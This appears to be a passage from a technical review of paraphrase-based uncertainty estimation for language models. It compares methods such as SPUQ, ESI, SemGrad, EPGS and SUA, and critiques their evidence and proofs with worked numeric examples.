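| SPUQ | 80.3 | 79.6 | 72.8 | 77.6 |
| Inv-Entropy | 79.9 | 76.2 | 70.6 | 75.6 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 78.2 | 80.3 | 76.3 | 78.3 |
| Semantic entropy | 76.8 | 78.2 | 73.3 | 76.1 |

On average, the rewording methods do no better than good methods that repeat the same question. But of the eleven methods in this part of the evaluation, SPUQ and Inv-Entropy are the best two on TriviaQA and the worst two on CoQA.

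This may be because TriviaQA tests recall, where the wording may affect whether the model retrieves a fact, while CoQA gives the model a passage to answer from. CoQA's questions also come from conversations and often refer back to earlier turns, so they may be harder to paraphrase without changing their meaning. ESI's lead over SAR on CoQA also almost disappeared with more recent models.

The TriviaQA result comes mainly from DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 mini, which each answered nearly 90% of the questions correctly. That leaves only about 60 wrong answers per model, so even a gap of six points is uncertain, such as the one between SPUQ (78.6) and SelfCheckGPT (72.4) with GPT-5 mini.

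Inv-Entropy's weak average may be partly due to the smaller sampling budget. Song and colleagues used ten wordings and several answers to each, and with only one answer per wording, their results were worse on every dataset. Inv-Entropy still had the lowest average calibration error of the eleven methods, 12.0 (out of 100) compared with 14.5 for SPUQ. But most of these methods don't produce a probability, so the evaluation had to convert their scores, and the calibration error depends partly on that conversion.

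A much simpler approach did better than either method. It asks the model to list candidate answers, including "none of the above", with probabilities that sum to one. Asking once gave an average AUROC of 77.1, close to SPUQ's result from five questions. Asking five times and combining the replies gave 82.5, with a calibration error of 8.6. Anyone who can see only a model's text output has good reason to try this before rewording the question.

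### Pooling answers across rewordings

SPUQ asks whether other wordings support one particular answer. Cox and colleagues instead combine the answers to all the wordings into a single sample and measure how spread out it is. They see prompt sensitivity as a form of generalisation error, in which the model has learned to map particular sequences of tokens to answers when it should have learned to map meanings to answers. On this view, the distribution to measure belongs to the meaning of the question, and they define it as the average over its $m$ possible wordings:

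$$Q(c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} Q(t_i)$$

Here $c$ is the meaning and $Q(t_i)$ is the model's answer distribution under wording $t_i$. They use a theorem about long-run averages to show that sampling enough wordings recovers $Q(c)$. The theorem doesn't show that $Q(c)$ is closer to the truth than any single $Q(t_i)$, which has to be tested by experiment.

The method draws $n_s$ answers to each of $n_p$ paraphrases and represents each answer as a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together. The total variance of these points then splits exactly into two parts:

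$$U_{\text{total}} = U_{\text{sampling}} + U_{\text{wording}}$$

The sampling part is the average variance among answers to the same paraphrase. The wording part, which Cox and colleagues call epistemic, is the variance of the paraphrases' average answers.

For example, Boston can be coded as 1 and New York as 0. If a model gives Boston a probability of 0.8 under one wording and 0.5 under another, the sampling part is 0.205 and the wording part is 0.0225, so wording accounts for about 10% of the total. If the probability instead changes from 0.99 to 0.01, the two parts are 0.010 and 0.240, and wording accounts for 96%.

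The most useful experiment kept the number of answers at twelve and varied how many wordings they came from. The paper's stated aim is better calibration, but it measures AUROC, which tests only ranking. The table shows the total variance's AUROC, multiplied by 100.

| Model and question set | 1 wording, 12 answers | 4 wordings, 3 answers each | 6 wordings, 2 answers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 83.5 | 87.4 | 86.4 |
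| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 69.2 | 71.1 | 72.0 |
| Llama 2 chat 7B, TriviaQA | 79.2 | 82.5 | 83.6 |
| Llama 2 chat 7B, Natural Questions | 68.1 | 72.9 | 73.1 |
| Llama 2 base 7B, TriviaQA | 87.5 | 88.1 | 88.1 |
| Llama 2 base 7B, Natural Questions | 77.8 | 77.9 | 77.9 |

With GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, one answer to each of six wordings scored 84.9, higher than twelve answers to a single wording. Semantic entropy also improved, from 80.1 to 83.1, when the twelve answers came from four wordings instead of one, so the benefit doesn't depend on the variance measure. This second comparison is better evidence for rewording than the one between ESI and ICE (the method that groups 100 pooled answers by meaning), because the number of answers stays at twelve.

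The evidence is weaker that the wording part measures missing knowledge and the sampling part measures something else. With four wordings and GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, the wording part alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 87.0, and the sampling part with 86.9. If only the wording part reflected what the model doesn't know, we would expect it to predict errors better. The two parts may be hard to distinguish here because an average of three answers is noisy.

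The table also suggests that rewording helps the chat model, which has had further training on human feedback, far more than the base model. Cox and colleagues conclude that this training makes models more sensitive to wording. As further evidence, they report the share of variance due to wording, which is higher for the chat model:

$$\rho = \frac{U_{\text{wording}} + \epsilon}{U_{\text{total}} + 2\epsilon}, \qquad \epsilon = 0.0001$$

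The small constant $\epsilon$ avoids division by zero, but it also makes $\rho$ equal 0.5 when the model gives the same answer all twelve times, because both variances are then zero. The score therefore counts perfectly stable behaviour as half due to wording. A chat model that repeats itself more often would have a higher average $\rho$ for that reason alone.

The published figures fit this explanation. With two wordings of a TriviaQA question, $\rho$ averages 38.0% for the chat model and 34.0% for the base model, while a model insensitive to wording should score about 17%. With six wordings, the insensitive model should score 50%, so the default value matters little, and the chat and base models score almost the same (53.5% and 52.8%). The gains in AUROC are better evidence for the paper's conclusion.

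### Replacing rewordings with a gradient

All these methods need someone to write the rewordings. *Gradients with Respect to Semantics Preserving Embeddings Tell the Uncertainty* (ICML 2026), by ESI's lead author and colleagues, presents SemGrad, which does not use rewordings in the scoring step. It estimates how much the answer's probability would change if the model's internal representation of the question shifted slightly.

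The estimate rests on a standard approximation. A hidden state is a list of numbers that the model computes at one token and one layer. If $h$ is the hidden state that carries the question's meaning, and a rewording moves it by a small amount $\delta$, then

$$\log p(\hat{y} \mid h + \delta) \approx \log p(\hat{y} \mid h) + \delta \cdot \nabla_h \log p(\hat{y} \mid h)$$

The gradient $\nabla_h$ gives the rate at which the log probability of the answer $\hat{y}$ changes with each number in $h$. If each number can change by at most 0.01, the log probability can change by at most roughly 0.01 times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. One gradient is enough to estimate the effect of any sufficiently small change to $h$, and computing it takes a single backward pass through the model.

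According to Papernotes' *SemGrad*, a third-party summary of the paper, the method selects the hidden states by finding positions in a small development set where paraphrases of one question have similar hidden states and different questions have dissimilar ones. For each model, the best token was the same across datasets. For Llama 3.1, it was a marker that opens the header of a conversational turn. The best layers were in the deeper half of the model, so SemGrad uses every layer in that half except the last.

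The score is the average absolute value of the gradient over these hidden states:

$$S = \frac{1}{|h|}\Big\| \nabla_h \sum_t \omega_t\, \ell_t \Big\|_1$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the log probability of the answer's token at position $t$, and the weight $\omega_t$ is the entropy of the token distribution at that position, as in ESI. With a Llama model, removing the weights lowered the AUROC by 3.4 points on TriviaQA and 0.4 on TruthfulQA. This result makes it more plausible that the weights also help ESI, though it also supports the suspicion that some of ESI's success on trivia comes from entropy.

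Earlier gradient methods used the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, which can overstate uncertainty on questions with several good answers. Suppose two answers are equally good and a perfect model gives each a probability of 0.5. Increasing the internal score of the answer it gave would still raise that answer's log probability, so the parameter gradient isn't zero and the model looks uncertain. The gradient with respect to the question's meaning can be zero, because rewording the question without changing its meaning should leave both probabilities at 0.5.

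The results for three models match this reasoning. The table shows AUROC multiplied by 100. ParaGrad is the equivalent score computed from the parameters of the model's output layer, and HybridGrad combines it with SemGrad.

| Method | SciQ | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAR | 74.9 | 84.1 | 67.0 | 75.3 |
| ParaGrad | 75.0 | 84.8 | 67.0 | 75.6 |
| SemGrad | 74.5 | 82.5 | 70.3 | 75.8 |
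| HybridGrad | 75.4 | 83.9 | 70.5 | 76.6 |

SemGrad leads SAR by 3.3 points on TruthfulQA but trails it on the two datasets whose questions have a single right answer. HybridGrad gives SemGrad a weight of $1 - e^{-\bar{\omega}}$, where $\bar{\omega}$ is the average token entropy, and gives ParaGrad the rest. SemGrad gets 28% of the weight at an average entropy of 0.325 and 95% at 3.0. This weighting treats high entropy as a sign that the question is open-ended, but entropy is also high when the model doesn't know the answer.

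A gradient can make a model look stable even when a rewording would reverse its answer, because rewordings aren't always small changes. Suppose the model chooses between two cities and gives Boston a probability of 0.999. The gradient of Boston's log probability with respect to the gap between the two cities' logits is only 0.001. If a rewording reduces that gap by 8, the gradient approximation predicts that Boston's probability will fall to about 0.991, but it actually falls to 0.25.

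The opposite error is also possible, because the gradient covers movement in every direction, including directions that turn the question into a different one. A model that knows baseball should change its answer when the question names a different player, but this sensitivity can raise the score. The lemma by Song and colleagues includes only directions that leave the true answer unchanged. SemGrad chooses where in the model to measure the gradient but doesn't restrict the directions.

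Papernotes reports that SemGrad takes about a tenth as long as sampling methods, or less. SemGrad needs access to a model's hidden states and gradients, so it only works with models that people can run themselves.

### Sampling prompts from a posterior

*Textual Bayes* (ICLR 2026) samples prompts from a posterior distribution, which gives higher probability to prompts that fit the available data better. The earlier methods all choose rewordings with a paraphraser or a rule, so the spread of those rewordings doesn't depend on evidence about the right answer.

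*Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026) shows how such sampling can work for text. It keeps several hypotheses written in ordinary language, each of which guides a model's predictions. At each step, a second model reads a hypothesis $\theta$ along with its recent errors and proposes a revision $\tilde{\theta}$. The method accepts the revision with probability

$$\alpha = \min\left(1, \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid \tilde{\theta})}{p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)}\right)$$

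where $\mathcal{D}$ is a small batch of labelled examples. A revision that explains the batch better always replaces the old hypothesis, and one that makes the batch half as probable replaces it half the time. The standard version of this procedure, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, also corrects for revisions that the second model is especially likely to propose. The published rule leaves that correction out, so the hypotheses need not follow the exact posterior.

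In this approach, labelled data shape the differences between samples, which restores some of what ESI loses by varying the wording instead of the parameters. But the approach needs those labels, and the sampled texts can differ in meaning. Disagreement among them therefore shows uncertainty about which instructions or hypothesis to use, rather than instability under rewording that preserves meaning.

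### What token-level comparison gains and loses

Comparing token distributions is useful mainly because it is more precise than comparing sampled answers. Suppose the probability of Boston is 0.8 under one wording and 0.5 under another. With five sampled answers to each, there is a 24% chance that Boston comes up at least as often under the second wording, which would hide or reverse the shift. ESI avoids this sampling error by using the two probabilities directly.

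A drawback of ESI is that it also counts changes of style, which a good measure of similarity between texts would ignore. It tracks a single answer, while SPUQ and the pooling method use the model's full answer to each rewording.

Comparing texts is also easier when a model reasons before it answers, because the model can reason afresh for each wording and only the conclusions need to be compared. For this reason, SPUQ and Inv-Entropy still worked in the June 2026 evaluation, where the models reasoned step by step by default. ESI, by contrast, keeps the original reasoning fixed.

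It is still unclear which method predicts errors best, since there appears to be no published test of ESI, SPUQ, Inv-Entropy and SemGrad on the same models and questions. For now, the choice usually depends on how much access the user has to the model. ESI can't be used with a closed model that returns only text. For short factual answers from an open model, it takes little enough compute to run alongside a sampling method, and a disagreement between the two would be a reason to check the answer.

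## What the shift shows: missing knowledge, ambiguity or sensitivity to wording

A model might answer "Boston Braves" to one wording of the Babe Ruth question and "New York Yankees" to another. Li and colleagues interpret such a change as epistemic uncertainty, meaning that the model hasn't learned the fact well enough. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* treats the same kind of disagreement as a sign that the question is ambiguous. A third possibility is that the question is clear and the model has learned the fact, but some wordings don't lead it to the correct answer.

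Each explanation for the shift calls for a different response. Looking up the answer helps if the model lacks the fact, and asking the user what they meant helps if the question is ambiguous. If the model is only sensitive to wording, taking the most common answer over several rewordings might be enough, although this barely changed GPT-3.5's accuracy on TruthfulQA in tests by Faghih and colleagues.

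Missing knowledge and sensitivity to wording also overlap. Cox and colleagues call variation between wordings epistemic because the model has failed to learn that different wordings mean the same thing. Ambiguity is easier to separate from the other two because it comes from the question rather than the model.

### Paraphrasing a question and clarifying it

A question is ambiguous if it has several reasonable meanings with different answers. For example, in "How many home runs did Babe Ruth hit for Boston?", "Boston" could mean the Red Sox, for whom he hit 49, or the Braves, for whom he hit 6.

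A good paraphrase keeps the ambiguity. "While playing for Boston, how many home runs did Babe Ruth hit?" could still refer to either team. A clarification removes the ambiguity, for example by replacing "Boston" with "the Boston Red Sox".

Input clarification ensembling (ICE), designed by Hou and colleagues (2024), generates several clarified versions of a question and combines the model's answers to them. If the answers differ between versions, the original question left out something that affects the answer. Any uncertainty that remains within a clarified version must have another source, such as missing knowledge. Li and colleagues compared ESI with a version of ICE that used paraphrases instead of clarifications, so their comparison doesn't test this way of measuring ambiguity.

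The table shows how the two approaches differ for a model that knows both of Ruth's Boston totals. It gives the mutual information between version and answer for two equally likely versions. This is 0 if the answer distributions are the same and 0.69 if the model is certain of a different answer for each version.

| Question and behaviour | Two paraphrases | Two clarified versions |
|---|---|---|
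| Boston total; always assumes the Red Sox | 0 | 0.69 |
| Boston total; splits evenly between 49 and 6 under both wordings | 0 | 0.69 |
| Boston total; assumes the Red Sox under one wording and the Braves under the other | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Last home run; answers Braves under one wording and Yankees under the other | 0.69 | Nothing to clarify |

Paraphrasing doesn't reveal the ambiguity in the first two rows, and in the last row it produces disagreement about an unambiguous question. Clarifying gives the same result in all three ambiguous cases. It works only if the model that writes the clarifications identifies both Boston teams.

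The third row is also a problem for ESI. A small change in wording can make a model switch from one interpretation to another, and ESI would then count ambiguity as epistemic uncertainty.

### Paraphrase disagreement as a measure of ambiguity

*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* divides a model's uncertainty into three sources and measures each by changing one thing at a time. For input ambiguity, GPT-5-nano writes five paraphrases of the question, and the model gives its greedy answer to each. For knowledge gaps, five slightly different fine-tuned versions of the model answer the original question. For decoding randomness, the original model answers that question five times with random sampling.

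In each case, the score is the semantic entropy of the five answers, with the clusters' total probabilities rescaled to sum to one. If three paraphrases give "Braves" with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and two give "Yankees" with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the clusters have weights of 0.69 and 0.31, and the score is 0.62.

According to the paper, a high score suggests that the question is underspecified and that the user may need to clarify it. But the paraphrasing prompt calls for questions with the same meaning, so each paraphrase should inherit any ambiguity in the original. The paper's example is a question about which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the US on 10 December 1993. It gets an input ambiguity of 0.72, even though it specifies the composer, the country and the date and leaves the user little to clarify.

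The researchers tested how well each score predicts errors on TriviaQA and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The table shows AUROC.

| Question set and model | Input ambiguity | Knowledge gaps | Decoding randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B | 0.705 | 0.499 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA, Gemma 3 27B | 0.761 | 0.498 | 0.636 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 0.518 | 0.598 | 0.533 |
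| GSM8K, Gemma 3 27B | 0.334 | 0.500 | 0.383 |

On TriviaQA, disagreement between paraphrases predicts errors fairly well for both models, and it is the best of the three scores for Gemma. This is evidence that rewording is useful, but not that it measures ambiguity. Both models answered the same questions, so the questions' ambiguity alone can't explain why the best score differs between them. The paper attributes the larger model's errors to sensitivity to phrasing, which is a property of the model.

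The knowledge score could have helped separate missing knowledge from the other explanations, but it does no better than guessing on TriviaQA, where missing knowledge should matter most. The five versions of the model are probably too alike, because they differ only in the random seed used for one round of light fine-tuning. They may mostly repeat the same answer, so the score's poor result doesn't show that paraphrase disagreement comes from something other than missing knowledge.

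The GSM8K results are hard to interpret. For Gemma 3 27B, the input ambiguity score has an AUROC of 0.334, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, and a calibration error of 0.920, close to the maximum of 1. An error that large means that the predicted and actual failure rates were at opposite ends of the scale for nearly every question. Gemma 3 27B solves most such problems, so the automatic labels or the grouping of answers by meaning probably failed on long worked solutions. The paper also gives two rules for labelling an answer as correct, one based on Rouge-L and one on entailment.

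A further analysis sorted the TriviaQA questions into a three-by-three grid by whether paraphrase disagreement and decoding randomness were low, moderate or high. The failure rate rose from 0.17 when both were low to 0.83 when both were high, so combining the two scores can be useful.

Calibration showed the reverse pattern, with an error of 0.635 where both scores were lowest and 0.125 where both were highest. The researchers conclude that the model is underconfident when it seems most certain. This is hard to reconcile with their definition of calibration error, which compares the actual failure rate with a predicted rate that rises with the uncertainty score. Only 17% of answers were wrong where both scores were lowest, so an error of 0.635 requires an average predicted failure rate of at least 0.47, even though these questions have the lowest uncertainty. The calibration figures are therefore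 harder to trust than the failure rates.

### Questions built to be ambiguous

*Why Don't You Know?* tests ambiguity more cleanly because it compares versions of the same question. GPT-5 drafted the dataset's 539 sets of three questions, and people checked and often edited them. The first version in each set has one right answer. The second has more than one, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out essential information, as when it asks which club first won "all three of those tournaments" without naming the tournaments.

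The right response to the third version is to ask for clarification, so any definite answer counts as an error in the study. Three of the five models never asked, and the model that asked most often did so only 3.5% of the time.

Adding these ambiguous questions to the single-answer ones lowered AUROC in 79 of 80 combinations of method and model. The AUROC of semantic entropy with Gemma 3 12B fell from 0.804 to 0.734. For GPT-4.1, the best method on single-answer questions was the model's stated confidence, and its AUROC fell from 0.921 to 0.662. The models tended to pick one interpretation and answer confidently, so they often seemed more certain about an ambiguous question than about a single-answer question they got wrong.

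Questions with several right answers cause the opposite problem. If a question has $N$ equally good answers and a model gives each a probability of $1/N$, the negative log probability of its answer is $\log N$, which is 0.69 for two answers and 2.30 for ten, even though every answer is right. With Llama 3.3 70B, semantic entropy's AUROC fell from 0.847 on single-answer questions to 0.648 on multiple-answer ones. The paper also cites Tomov and colleagues, who found that uncertainty methods can become nearly random under aleatoric uncertainty.

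The effect depends on the model. With Qwen 2.5 14B, semantic entropy barely changed, from 0.767 to 0.761. The researchers suggest that a smaller model may have learned only one of the right answers and produce it repeatedly, while a larger one divides its probability among several.

None of the 16 methods in this study rewords the question. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* tests rewording but doesn't separate ambiguous questions from clear ones. So neither study shows how ambiguity affects a rewording score.

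ESI should handle questions with multiple right answers better, and its larger gains on AmbigQA are consistent with this. Ambiguous questions are harder because a model may interpret "Boston" as the Red Sox under every paraphrase, and ESI would then miss the ambiguity just as the 16 methods do.

Running ESI on these sets of questions would test the interpretations. If the shift measures ambiguity, it should be larger for the ambiguous version of a question than for the clear one, even when the model answers the clear one correctly. If it measures missing knowledge, it should be large mainly when the model gets the clear version wrong. A large shift on clear questions that the model usually answers correctly would suggest that it measures sensitivity to wording.

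### Errors that survive every rewording

In the TriviaQA grid, 17% of answers were wrong even where both kinds of disagreement were lowest. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, study confident, stable errors, which they call stubborn hallucinations. They define one as a wrong answer for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\Big[D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x+\epsilon)\big)\Big] \le \delta$$

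Here $\epsilon$ is a small random change to the question's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens, and $\delta$ is a small threshold. The left-hand side has the same form as the KL version of ESI, with random noise in place of rewordings. By definition, a score of that form can't distinguish these errors from stable correct answers.

Liew and colleagues therefore look for a difference in the model's parameters. They examine how the loss, which is the negative log probability of the model's own answer, changes when the parameters change slightly. They hypothesise that well-supported facts lie in flat regions, where a small change hardly affects the loss, and that stubborn errors lie in sharp regions because the model has memorised a rare or noisy pattern.

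Measuring sharpness directly takes a lot of computation, so they perturb the input embeddings instead. They justify this with a lemma that a small change to the embeddings is locally equivalent to some change in the parameters.

The proof constructs the equivalent change. Noise in the embeddings moves a hidden state $h$ near the end of the model to $h + \Delta h$, so a layer with weights $W$ outputs $W(h + \Delta h)$. The original hidden state would have given the same output if the weights had changed by

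$$\Delta W = \frac{W \Delta h\, h^{\top}}{\|h\|^2}$$

because $\Delta W h = W \Delta h$. In one dimension, a weight of 2 and a hidden state of 3 give an output of 6. If noise raises the hidden state to 3.3, the output is 6.6, which a weight of 2.2 would have produced from the original state.

The lemma is not enough to link ESI to the classical approach, which varies the parameters among settings that are plausible given the training data. It shows only that some setting gives the same output, not that the training data support a weight of 2.2 as well as they support 2. It also covers only small changes, while a paraphrase can replace many tokens at once.

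The detection method is called embedding-perturbed gradient sensitivity, or EPGS. It picks out the named entity in the model's answer, such as "Boston Braves", and computes the gradient of the entity's loss with respect to the parameters of the last block of layers. It does this once with the original embeddings and once with noise added. The score is

$$S = \|g_{\text{clean}}\|\,\big(1 - \cos(g_{\text{clean}}, g_{\text{noisy}})\big)$$

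The second factor is 0 if the two gradients point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

In the main tests, EPGS had the highest AUROC in all 12 combinations of three models and four question sets. On TriviaQA with Llama 3 8B, it scored 0.813, against 0.723 for the next-best method. To isolate errors the model makes consistently, Liew and colleagues then kept only the questions for which five sampled answers largely agreed. EPGS again had the highest AUROC in all six comparisons, with scores from 0.698 to 0.782.

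However, the selection was imperfect. On Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B, a version of semantic entropy that counts only how often answers disagree scored 0.761, nearly as high as EPGS at 0.766. That score would be unlikely if the answers nearly always agreed. Liew and colleagues also chose these questions by repeating each one rather than rewording it, so some of the supposedly persistent errors might change if the question were reworded.

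They did compare noise with paraphrasing, but on the full question sets. Noise gave a higher AUROC in five of six cases, by 0.04 to 0.09, and tied in the sixth. This comparison doesn't show how well ESI would have done, because it measured how paraphrases changed EPGS's gradients, not the model's output probabilities.

The published results for adding the instruction "Please answer this:" match those for embedding noise to four decimal places in all six cases, so the two sets of figures may come from the same run.

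A larger concern is that the default noise is 8 to 47 times as large as the embeddings, depending on the model, so a lemma about small changes doesn't apply. Liew and colleagues take the method's stable performance across noise levels as evidence that sharpness is a large-scale property of the model.

But much of EPGS's signal may come from $\|g_{\text{clean}}\|$, which doesn't depend on the noise. This gradient norm tends to shrink as the probability of the answer approaches 1, so EPGS may partly measure ordinary confidence. Comparing EPGS with $\|g_{\text{clean}}\|$ alone would show how much the noise adds.

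The best evidence for the hypothesis is a direct measurement of sharpness for 50 correct facts and 50 stubborn errors, all with answer probabilities above 0.8. The errors were 2.5 times as sharp on average, but small differences in confidence could contribute to this gap. In a choice between two answers, the curvature of the loss with respect to the difference between their logits is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.16 at a probability of 0.8 but only 0.01 at 0.99. Comparing facts and errors with the same answer probability would rule out this explanation.

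Sharpness may also indicate memorisation rather than error. Liew and colleagues acknowledge that a rare but true fact can lie in a sharp region too, so EPGS may flag it as a hallucination.

### Confident answers that change with the wording

A model can also be certain under every wording but give different answers. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose a score for this case:

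$$\text{SUA}(x) = S(x) - \lambda H(x)$$

Here $S$ is the average divergence between the model's output distributions for the original question and its rewordings, $H$ is the entropy of the original distribution, and $\lambda$ is a weight with a suggested value of 1. A positive score means the output changes more than you would expect from the model's expressed uncertainty.

ESI multiplies the shift by entropy, while SUA subtracts entropy from the shift. The table compares them for one-token answers, one rewording and $\lambda = 1$, with KL divergence as the shift in SUA.

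| Probability of Boston, original and reworded | KL divergence | SUA | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 4.50 | 4.45 | 0.050 |
| 0.80 and 0.50 | 0.19 | −0.31 | 0.113 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 0 | −0.06 | 0 |

SUA singles out the model that confidently contradicts itself, while ESI ranks that model below the hesitant one. But SUA gives its lowest score to the model in the third row, which is only guessing between two cities. ESI doesn't flag that model either, although the model's entropy is at its maximum. Hiremath and Hiremath recommend checking entropy separately for questions the model doesn't know. Neither the two scores nor entropy can detect the repeated error in the last row.

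Hiremath and Hiremath also use disagreement across paraphrases to measure the sensitivity part of their score and, when repeated samples all agree, to estimate the question's ambiguity. The disagreement doesn't show which of the two caused it.

Their main theoretical claim is that SUA limits the worst-case risk, which is the largest expected loss under any allowed rewording. The part of the argument that holds uses the largest shift:

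$$R_{\text{worst}}(x) \le R(x) + L \max_{x'} D\big(p(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x')\big)$$

Here $R(x)$ is the risk for the original question, $D$ is the chosen divergence, and $L$ is a constant that relates divergence to loss. Hiremath and Hiremath then replace the maximum with the average, $S(x)$. The average is usually smaller than the maximum and never larger, so the worst-case risk can exceed the new limit.

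For example, suppose a model is certain of the correct answer, Boston, under the original wording and nine of ten equally likely rewordings, but splits its probability evenly between Boston and New York under the tenth. Let $D$ be total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, so that $L = 1$. The largest shift is 0.5 and the average is 0.05. The original risk and entropy are both zero, so the claimed limit on the worst-case risk is 0.05, but the risk under the tenth rewording is 0.5.

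The proof has other errors. It adds and subtracts the same entropy term but later drops only the added one. If rewording changes nothing, the resulting inequality can imply that the risk is smaller than itself. A later step replaces the entropy term with $\lambda H$ but gets the direction of the inequality wrong. The paper's guarantee about when a model should decline to answer relies on the same bound, so it fails too.

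Even a valid bound of this kind would be weak evidence about accuracy, because the paper calculates risk from the model's own probabilities, not from whether its answers are correct. In the first row of the table, the model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.99 under both wordings. Its risk is therefore 0.01 each time, although at least one of the two answers must be wrong.

The experiments don't make up for these problems. The paper reports an AUROC of 0.741 on question answering for a model trained to reduce its SUA score, compared with 0.658 for agreement between sampled answers from a standard model. It doesn't name the language models or datasets behind its results, and its printed example of a perturbed question is identical to the original. The paper alone isn't enough to show that anyone ran the experiments. However, SUA would be easy to test alongside ESI because both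 can use the same token distributions.
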